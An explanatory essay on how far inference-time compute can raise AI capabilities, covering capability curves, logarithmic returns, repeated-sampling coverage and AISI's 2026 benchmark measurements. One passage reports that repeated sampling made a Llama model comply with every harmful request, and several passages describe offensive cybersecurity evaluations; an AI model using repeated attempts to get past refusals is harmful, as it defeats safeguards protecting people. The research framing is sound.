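# How much further inference-time scaling can raise AI capabilities

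## What is inference-time scaling, and what would it mean for its gains to run out?

Inference-time scaling means getting better results from an AI model by letting it use more computation on each task, through longer reasoning, more attempts or more agents. The computation a trained model uses on a task is called inference-time compute or test-time compute. It is separate from training compute, which the developer uses once, before anyone uses the model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes scaling from learning at test time. Scaling uses more search, checking or tools and typically leaves the model unchanged, while learning changes the model's internal state.

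Developers have relied heavily on inference-time scaling since 2024, and forecasts of when it will stop producing gains differ widely. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because "running out" can mean several things.

### How a model uses more compute

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word by OpenAI's rule of thumb. An answer twice as long takes about twice the compute (Raschka, *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference*, 2025), so token counts are a rough measure of inference-time compute.

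A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before it answers. During training, the model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. The method works most easily where a program can do the scoring, as with mathematics problems that have known answers or code that has to pass tests. R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote 16 answers to each training question. Its accuracy and the length of its answers rose together during training, according to *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), the slides of a Stanford lecture by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown.

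The simplest way to use more compute at inference time is to let a model reason for longer. A model can also use tools, running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of rounds, inside a program (a "scaffold") that passes text back and forth. Both are forms of serial scaling, in which one line of work grows longer and each step builds on the last. Parallel scaling divides the compute among several attempts or agents working at the same time. For example, 10 million tokens can go to one long run or to ten separate runs of 1 million each. The long run gives the model more room to explore and fix its mistakes, while the ten short runs raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Parallel work also finishes sooner, though Brown considers its simple forms, such as voting among independent answers, less efficient per unit of compute. Teams of agents can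 combine the two approaches, with each agent working through its own long task.

When a model makes several attempts at a problem in parallel, something has to choose which answer to use. In 2024, OpenAI entered a model in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. The model wrote many more candidate programs than that, and a selection procedure chose which 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 when submissions were picked at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. The model could therefore write better programs if it sampled enough of them, but something had to recognise them. Researchers use "coverage" to mean the share of problems for which at least one of many attempts is correct, and "verifier" to mean anything that judges whether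 an answer is right.

### From the o1 chart to budgets of 100 million tokens

Game-playing programs used inference-time scaling before language models did. DeepMind's 2017 Go program, AlphaGo Zero, called its neural network thousands of times to search through moves and countermoves, according to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Early gains with language models levelled off quickly. Google's Minerva went from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems when researchers sampled many answers and took the most common one for each problem, but Brown says the gain flattened before 100 samples.

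The current period began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the reasoning model o1 with two plots of its accuracy on AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam. Accuracy rose steadily with the compute spent on reinforcement learning in one plot and with test-time compute in the other. The horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers on them, so the plots showed that more thinking helped but not how much more it took. GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% on average with a single attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts.

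The time models spend on a task has since grown from seconds for o1 to minutes for its successor o3, then to hours for the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Brown, the scaffolds of 2026 work for days or weeks. Token limits in tests have also risen. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test. It raised the limit for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million.

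Those budgets count input tokens as well as the text the model writes, so the model writes much less than the totals suggest. An agent rereads the record of its work at every step, so 100 steps with a 100,000-token record use 10 million tokens, nearly all of them input. When the record grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary. This technique, called compaction, lets a run continue beyond the context window, which is the most text a model can take into account at one time.

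### How to read a capability curve

A single score hides all this, so AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 summary of the same research, recommends reporting a capability curve, which plots performance against inference-time compute, usually on a logarithmic axis. To see how these curves work, suppose an older and a newer model attempt the same tasks, tokens cost $1 per million, and every run uses its whole budget.

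| Tokens per task | Cost per task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.10 | 20% | 25% |
| 1 million | $1 | 35% | 43% |
| 10 million | $10 | 50% | 61% |
| 100 million | $100 | 51% | 79% |
| 1 billion | $1,000 | 51% | 80% |

On an ordinary axis the older model's curve would shoot up at the left edge and then run flat for the rest of the page. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase the same width, and the first three points then fall on a straight line:

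score = 20 + 15 × log₁₀(tokens / 100,000)

Each tenfold increase adds 15 points, and each doubling adds about 4.5. These returns are logarithmic. The first 15 points cost an extra $0.90 per task, and the next 15 cost an extra $9. The central point of the philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) is that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis looks like steady progress, even though costs rise exponentially for constant gains. Real curves often have this shape over a wide range. In cybersecurity tests, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found about the same absolute gain in success rate from every doubling of the token budget.

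Comparing models means comparing whole curves. If a new model's curve is the old one shifted left, the new model does the same work for a constant factor less. Ord considers a steeper slope or a higher plateau a more substantial advance, and the newer model in the table has both.

A plateau is the part of the curve where more compute brings little or no further gain, and what counts as "little" is a matter of choice. McFadyen and colleagues take the rise in score between half the maximum budget and the full maximum, convert it into points per tenfold increase in compute, and call it a plateau if the result is below 1, which means a gain of less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling. This test is strict, since a curve that gains 2 points per tenfold increase still counts as rising, although a thousand times more compute would add only 6 points.

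These curves cannot fall because the scoring rule gives a run credit from its first correct answer onward, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first submission, or only the last, lowered the solve rates on most of the tests.

### Three meanings of "running out"

The older model in the table does not improve past 10 million tokens. Forecasters who say that inference-time scaling has hit a wall sometimes mean only that one fixed model has stopped improving on one set of tasks. Even that claim depends on how the evaluators ran the model, because a time limit, a cap on the number of steps or a poor way of handling long records can flatten a curve that would otherwise have kept rising.

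One model's plateau doesn't show where the next model will level off. In the table, the largest useful budget, beyond which extra tokens add almost nothing, grows from 10 million to 100 million tokens between the two generations. Useful budgets also grew in cybersecurity. Many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes, but from November 2025, AISI and Irregular saw new models make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Inference-time scaling would run out in this sense if each new model levelled off at the same budget as its predecessor. Models could still score higher at every budget, but the improvement would have to come from training.

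Further scaling can stop being worth the price long before the solve rate levels off. Suppose a solved task is worth $200 to a customer of the newer model. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens costs $9 more per task and solves 18 more tasks in every hundred, or $50 for each additional solution. The next tenfold increase also solves 18 more in every hundred, but it costs $90 more per task, or $500 for each additional solution. The customer therefore stops at 10 million tokens, even though the solve rate is still rising by as much with each tenfold increase.

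The same table therefore supports three different conclusions. The older model has stopped improving, the largest useful budget is still growing, and further compute is no longer worth its price for this customer. Other combinations are equally possible. If the largest useful budget stayed at 10 million tokens permanently while token prices collapsed, everyone could afford the full budget, but using more tokens than that would bring no further gains.

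The price limit also depends on the buyer and the year. Forethought's essay estimates that when o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the run cost about $3,000 per puzzle, for work that an untrained person would do for $3. Hardly anyone would pay that for a puzzle, but Brown asks what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was an open problem at the time of his lecture. The mathematician Levent Alpöge has since proved it with Anthropic's model Claude, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Ord estimated in early 2025 that better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about four a year, which would bring the $500 solution down to $50 in some 20 months. He later worried that the cost burden would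 last, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the price of any given capability drops quickly.

Growing budgets also do not by themselves show that the price limit is getting close. Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that a model may use more tokens because it is doing bigger jobs. If it moves from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks and uses ten times as many tokens, its cost as a fraction of a human's pay has not changed. It starts to approach the limit when that fraction rises. Greenblatt suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from bigger jobs at a steady fraction, though the essay's curves are invented for illustration. AISI has since provided some empirical support, finding that the compute an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the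 time a skilled person would take, both in its own cybersecurity tasks and in software tasks from the research nonprofit METR.

### Why a score near 100% says nothing about the limit

Suppose another model solves 99% of the tasks at 1 million tokens and all of them at 10 million. Its curve is flat from there, so under the rule for plateaus it would be classed with the older model in the table. But the older model still fails half the tasks and can't solve more of them with more compute, while this one has no tasks left to solve. We don't know what it could do with 100 million tokens on harder problems.

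AISI ran into this problem in 2026 while estimating time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Estimating it requires some tasks long enough for the model to fail. The longest task in AISI's set of short cybersecurity challenges takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, success rates without this cap are so high that time horizons can't be calculated. AISI therefore keeps the cap, although it knows that doing so understates what the models can do.

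METR has the same problem with software tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded task set as nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there was little evidence to set the upper limit.

A flat curve can come from a weak model or a strong one. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, McFadyen and colleagues found plateaus for both the oldest model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its abilities, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps, when the test had little left to measure.

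## Why does each tenfold increase in compute tend to buy the same gain?

Each tenfold increase in compute tends to raise a model's score by the same number of points largely because benchmarks contain problems of very different difficulty. Nothing in the design of a language model requires this pattern. As its compute budget grows, a model solves the easy problems first and then needs several times more compute to solve each further batch. The effect is clearest in repeated attempts at the same problem, where the mathematics is short and researchers have measured the results.

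### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on any one attempt, and a verifier recognises a correct answer whenever one appears. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

coverage after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all attempts fail is 35% after ten attempts and about 1 in 38,000 after 100. This chance falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much better than logarithmic returns.

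On a logarithmic axis, the coverage of a single hard problem looks like a step. It stays low until k gets close to 1/p, then climbs from 10% to 90% as the number of attempts grows by a factor of about 22. A problem with p = 1 in 10,000 has the same step as one with p = 1 in 100, only further to the right. A curve that rises steadily over four orders of magnitude must therefore come from many problems whose steps lie at different places.

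### What happened with 10,000 attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made the first broad measurement of coverage. (This is Bradley Brown, not OpenAI's Noam Brown.) They collected 10,000 independent answers per problem from two Llama 3 models on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, they gave the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 up to 250 attempts per issue.

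Coverage rose on all five sets. DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the software issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Some of the weakest models gained the most. Pythia-160M, which was tiny even then, went from 0.27% to 57% on competition mathematics. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

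Many of the curves were nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. Brown and colleagues described most of them well with the formula

coverage ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the task. This is an S-curve with a long, fairly straight middle. It is steepest at 37% coverage, its slope stays within a fifth of that maximum between 20% and 60%, and by 80% the slope has roughly halved. With b = 0.3, the steepest part gains about 25 points per tenfold increase in attempts. The fit was poor in some cases, most obviously for the smaller Llama model on problems in Lean.

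Models from the same family had coverage curves of the same shape at different horizontal positions. To get from 20% to 40% coverage, for example, each model had to multiply its number of attempts by about the same factor.

In principle, a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write the correct answer, but this can take a very long time. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts. The larger Llama model solved every school-level word problem except one, which had a mistake in its answer key. These figures all assume a perfect verifier. On problems without an automatic checker, the usual ways of choosing an answer often failed to pick the correct one.

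### Why the average improves so much more slowly

When coverage is high, the formula of Brown and colleagues implies a failure rate of about a × k^(−b) after k attempts. This power law falls much more slowly than the failure rate on a single problem, which declines exponentially. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the failure rate.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noticed and resolved this conflict. They first checked individual problems, using the Pythia models' answers to 128 mathematics problems and other researchers' data on 159 harmful requests that models are supposed to refuse. Failures on each problem did fall exponentially. The slow decline appears only in the average, because a few problems have extremely low values of p and account for most of the failures once the model has solved the rest.

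The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. After k attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k. Suppose the density of problems near p = 0 is C × p^(b−1). The share with p below 1/k is then

∫ from 0 to 1/k of C × p^(b−1) dp = (C/b) × k^(−b)

so the average failure rate falls as k^(−b). The exact calculation averages (1 − p)^k over all the problems and gives C × Γ(b) × k^(−b) for large k, where Γ is the gamma function. Only the constant changes. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild assumptions: an average that follows this power law must come from a density of this form.

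The exponent b is smaller when more of the benchmark's problems are very hard. If b = 1, problems are spread evenly near p = 0, and ten times as many attempts cut failures by a factor of ten. If b = 0.05, hard problems are so common that the same increase cuts failures by only 11%. A failure rate of 90% would fall to 80%, 71%, 64% and 57% with successive tenfold increases, which is close to a straight line.

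As b approaches zero, the density approaches 1/p. Each tenfold range of p then holds the same number of problems, with as many between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, so returns are logarithmic. This density can't continue down to p = 0, because the number of problems would be infinite, so there has to be a hardest problem. Schaeffer and colleagues also worked out this case and found that failures fall exponentially again once k goes well past 1/p for the hardest problem.

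The theory also accounts for an exception. One Llama 3 model complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, and its failure rate fell faster than any power law because there was no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the average decline.

Schaeffer and colleagues offer two guesses about why so many benchmarks have the required spread of difficulty: people design benchmarks to include a range of difficulty, and researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat pattern. If these guesses are right, the slope of a capability curve depends on the benchmark as well as the model, and it may not carry over to work that nobody selected for a test.

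### When needs range from 10,000 to 100 million tokens

The same reasoning applies to one long attempt. Imagine a benchmark in which each task needs a fixed number of tokens, below which the model always fails and above which it always succeeds. The tasks' needs range from 10⁴ to 10⁸ tokens, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a quarter of the tasks fall in each of the four orders of magnitude. For a budget of z tokens in that range,

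share solved = log₁₀(z / 10⁴) / 4

With a budget of 100,000 tokens per task, a model solves 25% of the tasks. With 1 million it solves 50%, with 10 million 75%, and with 100 million all of them. Each tenfold increase adds 25 percentage points until no tasks remain, so raising the budget to a billion tokens adds nothing. If every run stops as soon as it succeeds, the hardest quarter of the tasks uses 90% of all the tokens.

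Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* uses the same formula for a single problem when we don't know even the order of magnitude of its difficulty. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds 25 percentage points to our estimated chance of solving the problem. If we spend 1 million tokens without success, we can rule out half the range, so the chance that the next tenfold increase will solve the problem rises from 25% to 50%, assuming that it can be solved at all.

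The even spread is a rough approximation, and the essay describes cases where it does not hold. If a task includes a long routine part that takes a known amount of compute, budgets smaller than that have no chance of success. A task may also have a slow but certain method, so that success jumps suddenly once the budget is large enough to run it.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, extended the argument to whole fields of research. If the difficulties of a field's problems range over several orders of magnitude, and the hard problems are on average no more valuable than the easy ones, each doubling of resources adds roughly the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt found roughly logarithmic returns whether people chose the best problems first, the easiest first, or worked on all of them at once. The approximation was worst when a field was close to completion. In one example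 with 100 problems, doubling total resources reduced the benefit of each extra unit of resources by a factor of only 1.4, instead of the predicted 2. Doubling the number of problems, which widened their range of difficulty, raised the factor to 1.9.

Other fields have also needed exponential growth in computing power. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes half or more of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power and the changes in algorithms needed to use it. Computing power in these fields grew at compound rates of 38% to 145% after 1990.

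### Picking the best of many draws

Many tasks have better and worse answers rather than a single right one, such as writing a faster program or finding a cheaper plan. The simplest way to use more compute on these tasks is to generate k candidates and keep the best. The gain depends on how often the model produces an exceptional candidate.

The best of k draws is roughly the value that one draw in k exceeds. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance of exceeding x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). Setting this equal to 1/k gives x = √(2 ln k). For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance is e^(−x), which gives x = ln k. In heavy-tailed distributions, extreme values are much more common. If the chance of exceeding x falls only as x^(−α), the best draw grows as k^(1/α). The table gives the expected best value for each type of distribution, with α = 2 and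 a minimum value of 1 in the heavy-tailed case.

| Draws | Normal | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 177 |

For the exponential distribution, each tenfold increase in the number of draws, k, soon adds a constant 2.3 to the best score. Gains from the normal distribution keep shrinking, while the heavy-tailed values roughly triple each time. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use a classical theorem that the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three types of distribution. One covers thin tails such as the normal and exponential, another covers heavy tails, and the third covers quantities with a fixed upper limit, which the best draw approaches.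 *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a single formula for the thin-tailed cases, in which the best score grows at most in proportion to (log k)^(1/θ), with θ = 2 for the normal distribution and θ = 1 for the exponential.

Logarithmic growth is the most that any distribution can offer if its upper tail thins out at least exponentially. Write M(t) for the average of e^(tX) over single draws X, and choose a positive t for which this average is finite. The average of e^(t × best) is at least e^(t × average best), because the exponential function curves upward. It is also at most k × M(t), because the largest of k positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms,

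average best ≤ (ln k + ln M(t)) / t

and only the ln k term grows.

There is a little evidence about which case applies to language models. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) took two partial solutions to an AIME problem, generated 5,000 continuations of each with a small Llama model, and scored them with another model. The upper tails of the scores looked like those of a truncated normal distribution, which implies returns slightly worse than logarithmic. Two partial solutions are a very small sample, and the scoring model's units are arbitrary, so a score of 4 might be worth much more than a score of 3. The calculation also assumes that the best draw can be recognised. If the score used to select it is flawed, results can get worse as k grows.

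### Looking further ahead

Searching a tree of possibilities also leads to logarithmic returns, but for a different reason. If a program considers 10 moves at every turn, it must check 10 positions to look one turn ahead, 100 to look two ahead, and 10^d to look d ahead. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore lets it look one turn further ahead. If each extra turn improves its play by about the same amount, its play improves logarithmically with compute.

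The same applies to any plan made of successive choices, and to designs that combine many parts. Good judgement about which options to ignore reduces the number of branches, but the number still multiplies at each level. In his log-x essay for Forethought, Ord gives the example of alpha-beta pruning, which lets game programs skip moves that can't affect their decision. At its best it halves the exponent, so 1 million positions are enough to look 12 turns ahead instead of six. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds two turns instead of one, which doubles the slope of the curve but leaves the returns logarithmic.

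This argument's weak point is its assumption that each level adds the same amount. An extra turn of foresight may hardly matter in some games, while the final step of a proof adds more than all the earlier ones combined.

### Does exponential cost mean that the method is failing?

Ord is pessimistic about these curves. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that computer scientists usually regard exponentially growing resource requirements as a sign that a problem is intractable, at least with the method in use. He thinks ordinary algorithmic progress doesn't change this, because it only shifts the curve to the left.

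Brute force, where a program keeps repeating the most basic approach, also typically needs exponentially more compute for steady gains. Ord compared the chart that introduced o1 with Brown and colleagues' coverage curves, which came from brute force, and found their shapes hard to tell apart. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, because OpenAI would otherwise hardly have needed so long to develop it, but the published chart provided little evidence of this. He also noted that on machine learning research tasks, human experts' scores rose much more steeply with extra time than those of the models available then.

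Ord is right about how much compute each extra point takes, but his inference from this to intractability is less convincing. Computer scientists normally use "exponential" to describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, as when each city added to a delivery route doubles the time needed to plan it. A percentage score on a benchmark doesn't measure size. In the example with tasks of 10⁴ to 10⁸ tokens, the capability curve is a perfect straight line on a logarithmic axis, yet we could say that a task ten times as large needs ten times as many tokens, which is linear growth.

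Brute-force search through an exponentially growing tree can produce the same straight line. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know how compute grows with the size of individual tasks. AISI found that agents need compute roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, which suggests that at least some software and cybersecurity work is closer to the linear case.

### Different scales give different verdicts

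The choice of performance measure can change the conclusion even when the runs are identical. One alternative to a percentage score is to count "nines" of reliability, so that 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. METR, in a review of ways to measure AI agents, gives the formula as −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Another alternative is the size of the largest task that the model can complete. The benchmark with evenly spread tasks looks like this on all three scales:

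| Tokens per task | Share solved | Nines | Largest task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25% | 0.12 | 100,000 tokens |
| 1 million | 50% | 0.30 | 1 million tokens |
| 10 million | 75% | 0.60 | 10 million tokens |
| 100 million | 100% | no failures left | 100 million tokens |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the share of tasks solved and a growing amount to the number of nines of reliability (99% is two nines), while the largest solvable task grows in direct proportion to the budget. The result for nines depends on the mixture of tasks. If the failure rate after k attempts follows the power law k^(−b), each tenfold increase in attempts adds b nines, and the percentage score rises by less each time. On a single problem with a perfect verifier, every attempt adds the same number of nines, so they grow in proportion to compute.

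Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the right scale depends on what the user values. They describe two software engineers who work with coding agents. One has to check the code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so a better model can offer at most 100% success. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate, and task length has no obvious upper limit. As models improve, the first engineer will care less and less about having the most expensive one, while the second will keep noticing the difference.

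They turn this into a theorem about two developers whose compute grows exponentially at different rates. If performance is measured on a scale with an upper limit, the gap between them eventually shrinks to zero. If the scale has no upper limit and growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Logarithmic growth is faster than that, so if it continued indefinitely, the developer with more compute would keep extending its lead.

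The theorem is mainly about training, but Fogelson and colleagues extend the idea to token budgets. They also mention evidence that weakens the case for optimism about inference. Elo ratings for board games have no built-in maximum, but they level off with more inference compute when the opponent plays perfectly, so an unbounded scale doesn't guarantee continued gains. METR's time horizons had also shown sharply diminishing returns to inference by 2025.

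Practical value can rise much faster than any of these measures. For example, METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability may be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. Ord accepts that financial returns could grow quickly even while standard measures of quality improve slowly. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reply to his essays, argues that logarithmic inference scaling would matter much less if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Its author was unsure whether such thresholds are common.

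### What would beat logarithmic returns?

A score can rise faster than a logarithmic trend for a while just because many tasks have similar difficulty. If most tasks in a benchmark need between 1 million and 3 million tokens, the score will jump in that range and then level off, so the mix of tasks alone can't sustain the faster rise.

Heavy-tailed quality would be enough if the verifier remains reliable for the most unusual candidates. Another possibility is that the number of candidates grows combinatorially. Economists have long treated new ideas as draws from a probability distribution, and *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) showed that thin-tailed distributions can still support exponential economic growth if the number of draws grows this way. Twenty ingredients allow about a million combinations, and thirty allow about a billion. An AI model would benefit from this growth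 only if it could find good combinations without testing each one.

Dividing a problem into parts that can be checked separately helps even more. Suppose a solution needs ten correct steps and the model gets each step right with probability 10%. A complete attempt succeeds once in 10 billion tries on average. If a verifier checks each step before the model goes on to the next, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. With n steps, the model needs about 10 × n single-step tries instead of 10^n complete attempts.

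Serial reasoning can have a similar advantage without an outside verifier, because later steps can use the results of earlier ones. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that one long chain of reasoning can match exponentially many short ones on certain problems about graphs, which are networks of points and links. Brown and colleagues kept their attempts separate, but expected models to do better if they could see test results or learn from previous attempts. If each failure raises the chance of success on the next attempt, the formula for independent attempts underestimates the gains.

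Training may also make the curve steeper. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simplified system in which the failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−b). The exponent b increases with the amount of training data, as fewer problems remain that are hard only because the model hasn't learned enough. Eventually b reaches a limit set by difficulty that no amount of training can remove, and additional compute is then better used for more attempts. Simulations and two small experiments, on image labels and school mathematics, agreed with the theory. But the system trains only a final linear layer, so its predictions may not hold for a whole language model. By contrast, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that stronger language models within a family had curves further to the left but no steeper.

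## Where have measured gains levelled off, and where are they still rising?

In AISI's 2026 tests, extra compute had almost stopped improving scores on medical questions and one set of software repairs, but it was still raising them in cybersecurity, command-line work and, for the newer models, advanced mathematics. McFadyen and colleagues ran these tests on 12 models, using seven benchmarks. Other groups have tested fewer kinds of work with larger budgets, in one case up to 10 billion tokens per attempt.

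### Seven benchmarks under similar rules

The main experiment tested six models on five benchmarks. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Both companies have since released stronger ones. Four of the benchmarks were TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (questions from many academic subjects). For the fifth, AISI used only the hard questions from HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations in which a grader checks each answer against criteria written by physicians.

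McFadyen and colleagues also drew on AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking a code or exploiting a flaw in a program. Five models attempted The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. Each attempt was limited to 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag challenges and 100 million on The Last Ones, including input tokens.

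On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted every task ten times. In half of the attempts, it learned after each answer whether that answer was correct, and the attempt ended with the first fully correct one. In the other half, it learned only that the program had saved its answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers, stopping earlier if it ran out of tokens or gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Compaction let attempts continue past the context window. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept these methods simple, so the results are a lower bound on what extra compute can do.

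To see what evaluators usually miss, McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their own token limits with scores at the usual ones. The usual limits were hard to establish because 42 of the 61 published sources with results on these benchmarks gave no token limit. For the two software benchmarks, they converted published limits on time or steps into tokens by checking how many tokens their own models had used by that point. The table shows the average gain across models, starting from the highest usual limit. AISI's limits include input tokens, whereas the usual limits for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench originally covered only the text a model writes. This makes little difference for short questions without tools.

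| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

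The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two limits. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but its budget grew by just 37%, so its curve was rising faster per tenfold increase than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. The slope might not have lasted to 100 million tokens, but there is no sign of a plateau at 10 million.

Gains levelled off most clearly on HealthBench, where a budget more than 600 times larger added a third of a point. The models still had much room to improve, since the median score was 0.38 out of 1 and no attempt earned a perfect score. McFadyen and colleagues can't tell whether the models lacked medical knowledge, the grader missed improvements, or the scaffold was poorly suited to the task.

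The two large gains are less certain than they look. McFadyen and colleagues report a margin of error of 10 to 11 points for both averages. They used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each problem is worth 8.3 points. Those problems came from the public part of the benchmark, which may have been in newer models' training data.

### Which curves were still rising at the limit?

McFadyen and colleagues set the threshold for a plateau at a gain of one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that rule, scores were still rising for all six models on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, all ten on the capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million, and three of the five on The Last Ones at 100 million.

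On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later models mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, every model kept improving well past the usual 64,000 tokens, but without feedback only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million. With feedback, Opus 4 was too. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off before 16,000 tokens.

The results for SWE-Bench Pro look erratic. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still rising with and without feedback, Opus 4.5 only without it, and Opus 4.6 only with it. The average slope was about one point per tenfold increase, which is the threshold for counting a curve as rising, so small chance differences decide how the rule classifies each model. Over the last doubling, the threshold is a gain of 0.3 points. Each model made 500 attempts in each condition, so one more success adds 0.2 points, and two late successes are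 enough to make a curve count as rising. McFadyen and colleagues expect the two GPT curves to flatten soon after the limit, based on their shape.

The TerminalBench result is more solid. Its gain of 1.3 points between 7.3 million and 10 million tokens corresponds to about 11 additional successes among each model's 860 attempts.

### Why AISI's software figures seem to disagree

AISI reports in its blog post on the research that software scores rose by about 25% when token budgets increased from 1 million to 10 million. At first, this seems to conflict with the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points in the table.

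Most of the difference comes from the starting point. Published evaluations allow from about 930,000 to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench, and from about 470,000 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The blog post starts from 1 million tokens, near the bottom of both ranges. The table starts from the top, so it leaves out the gains models made between those two points, which were most of the total.

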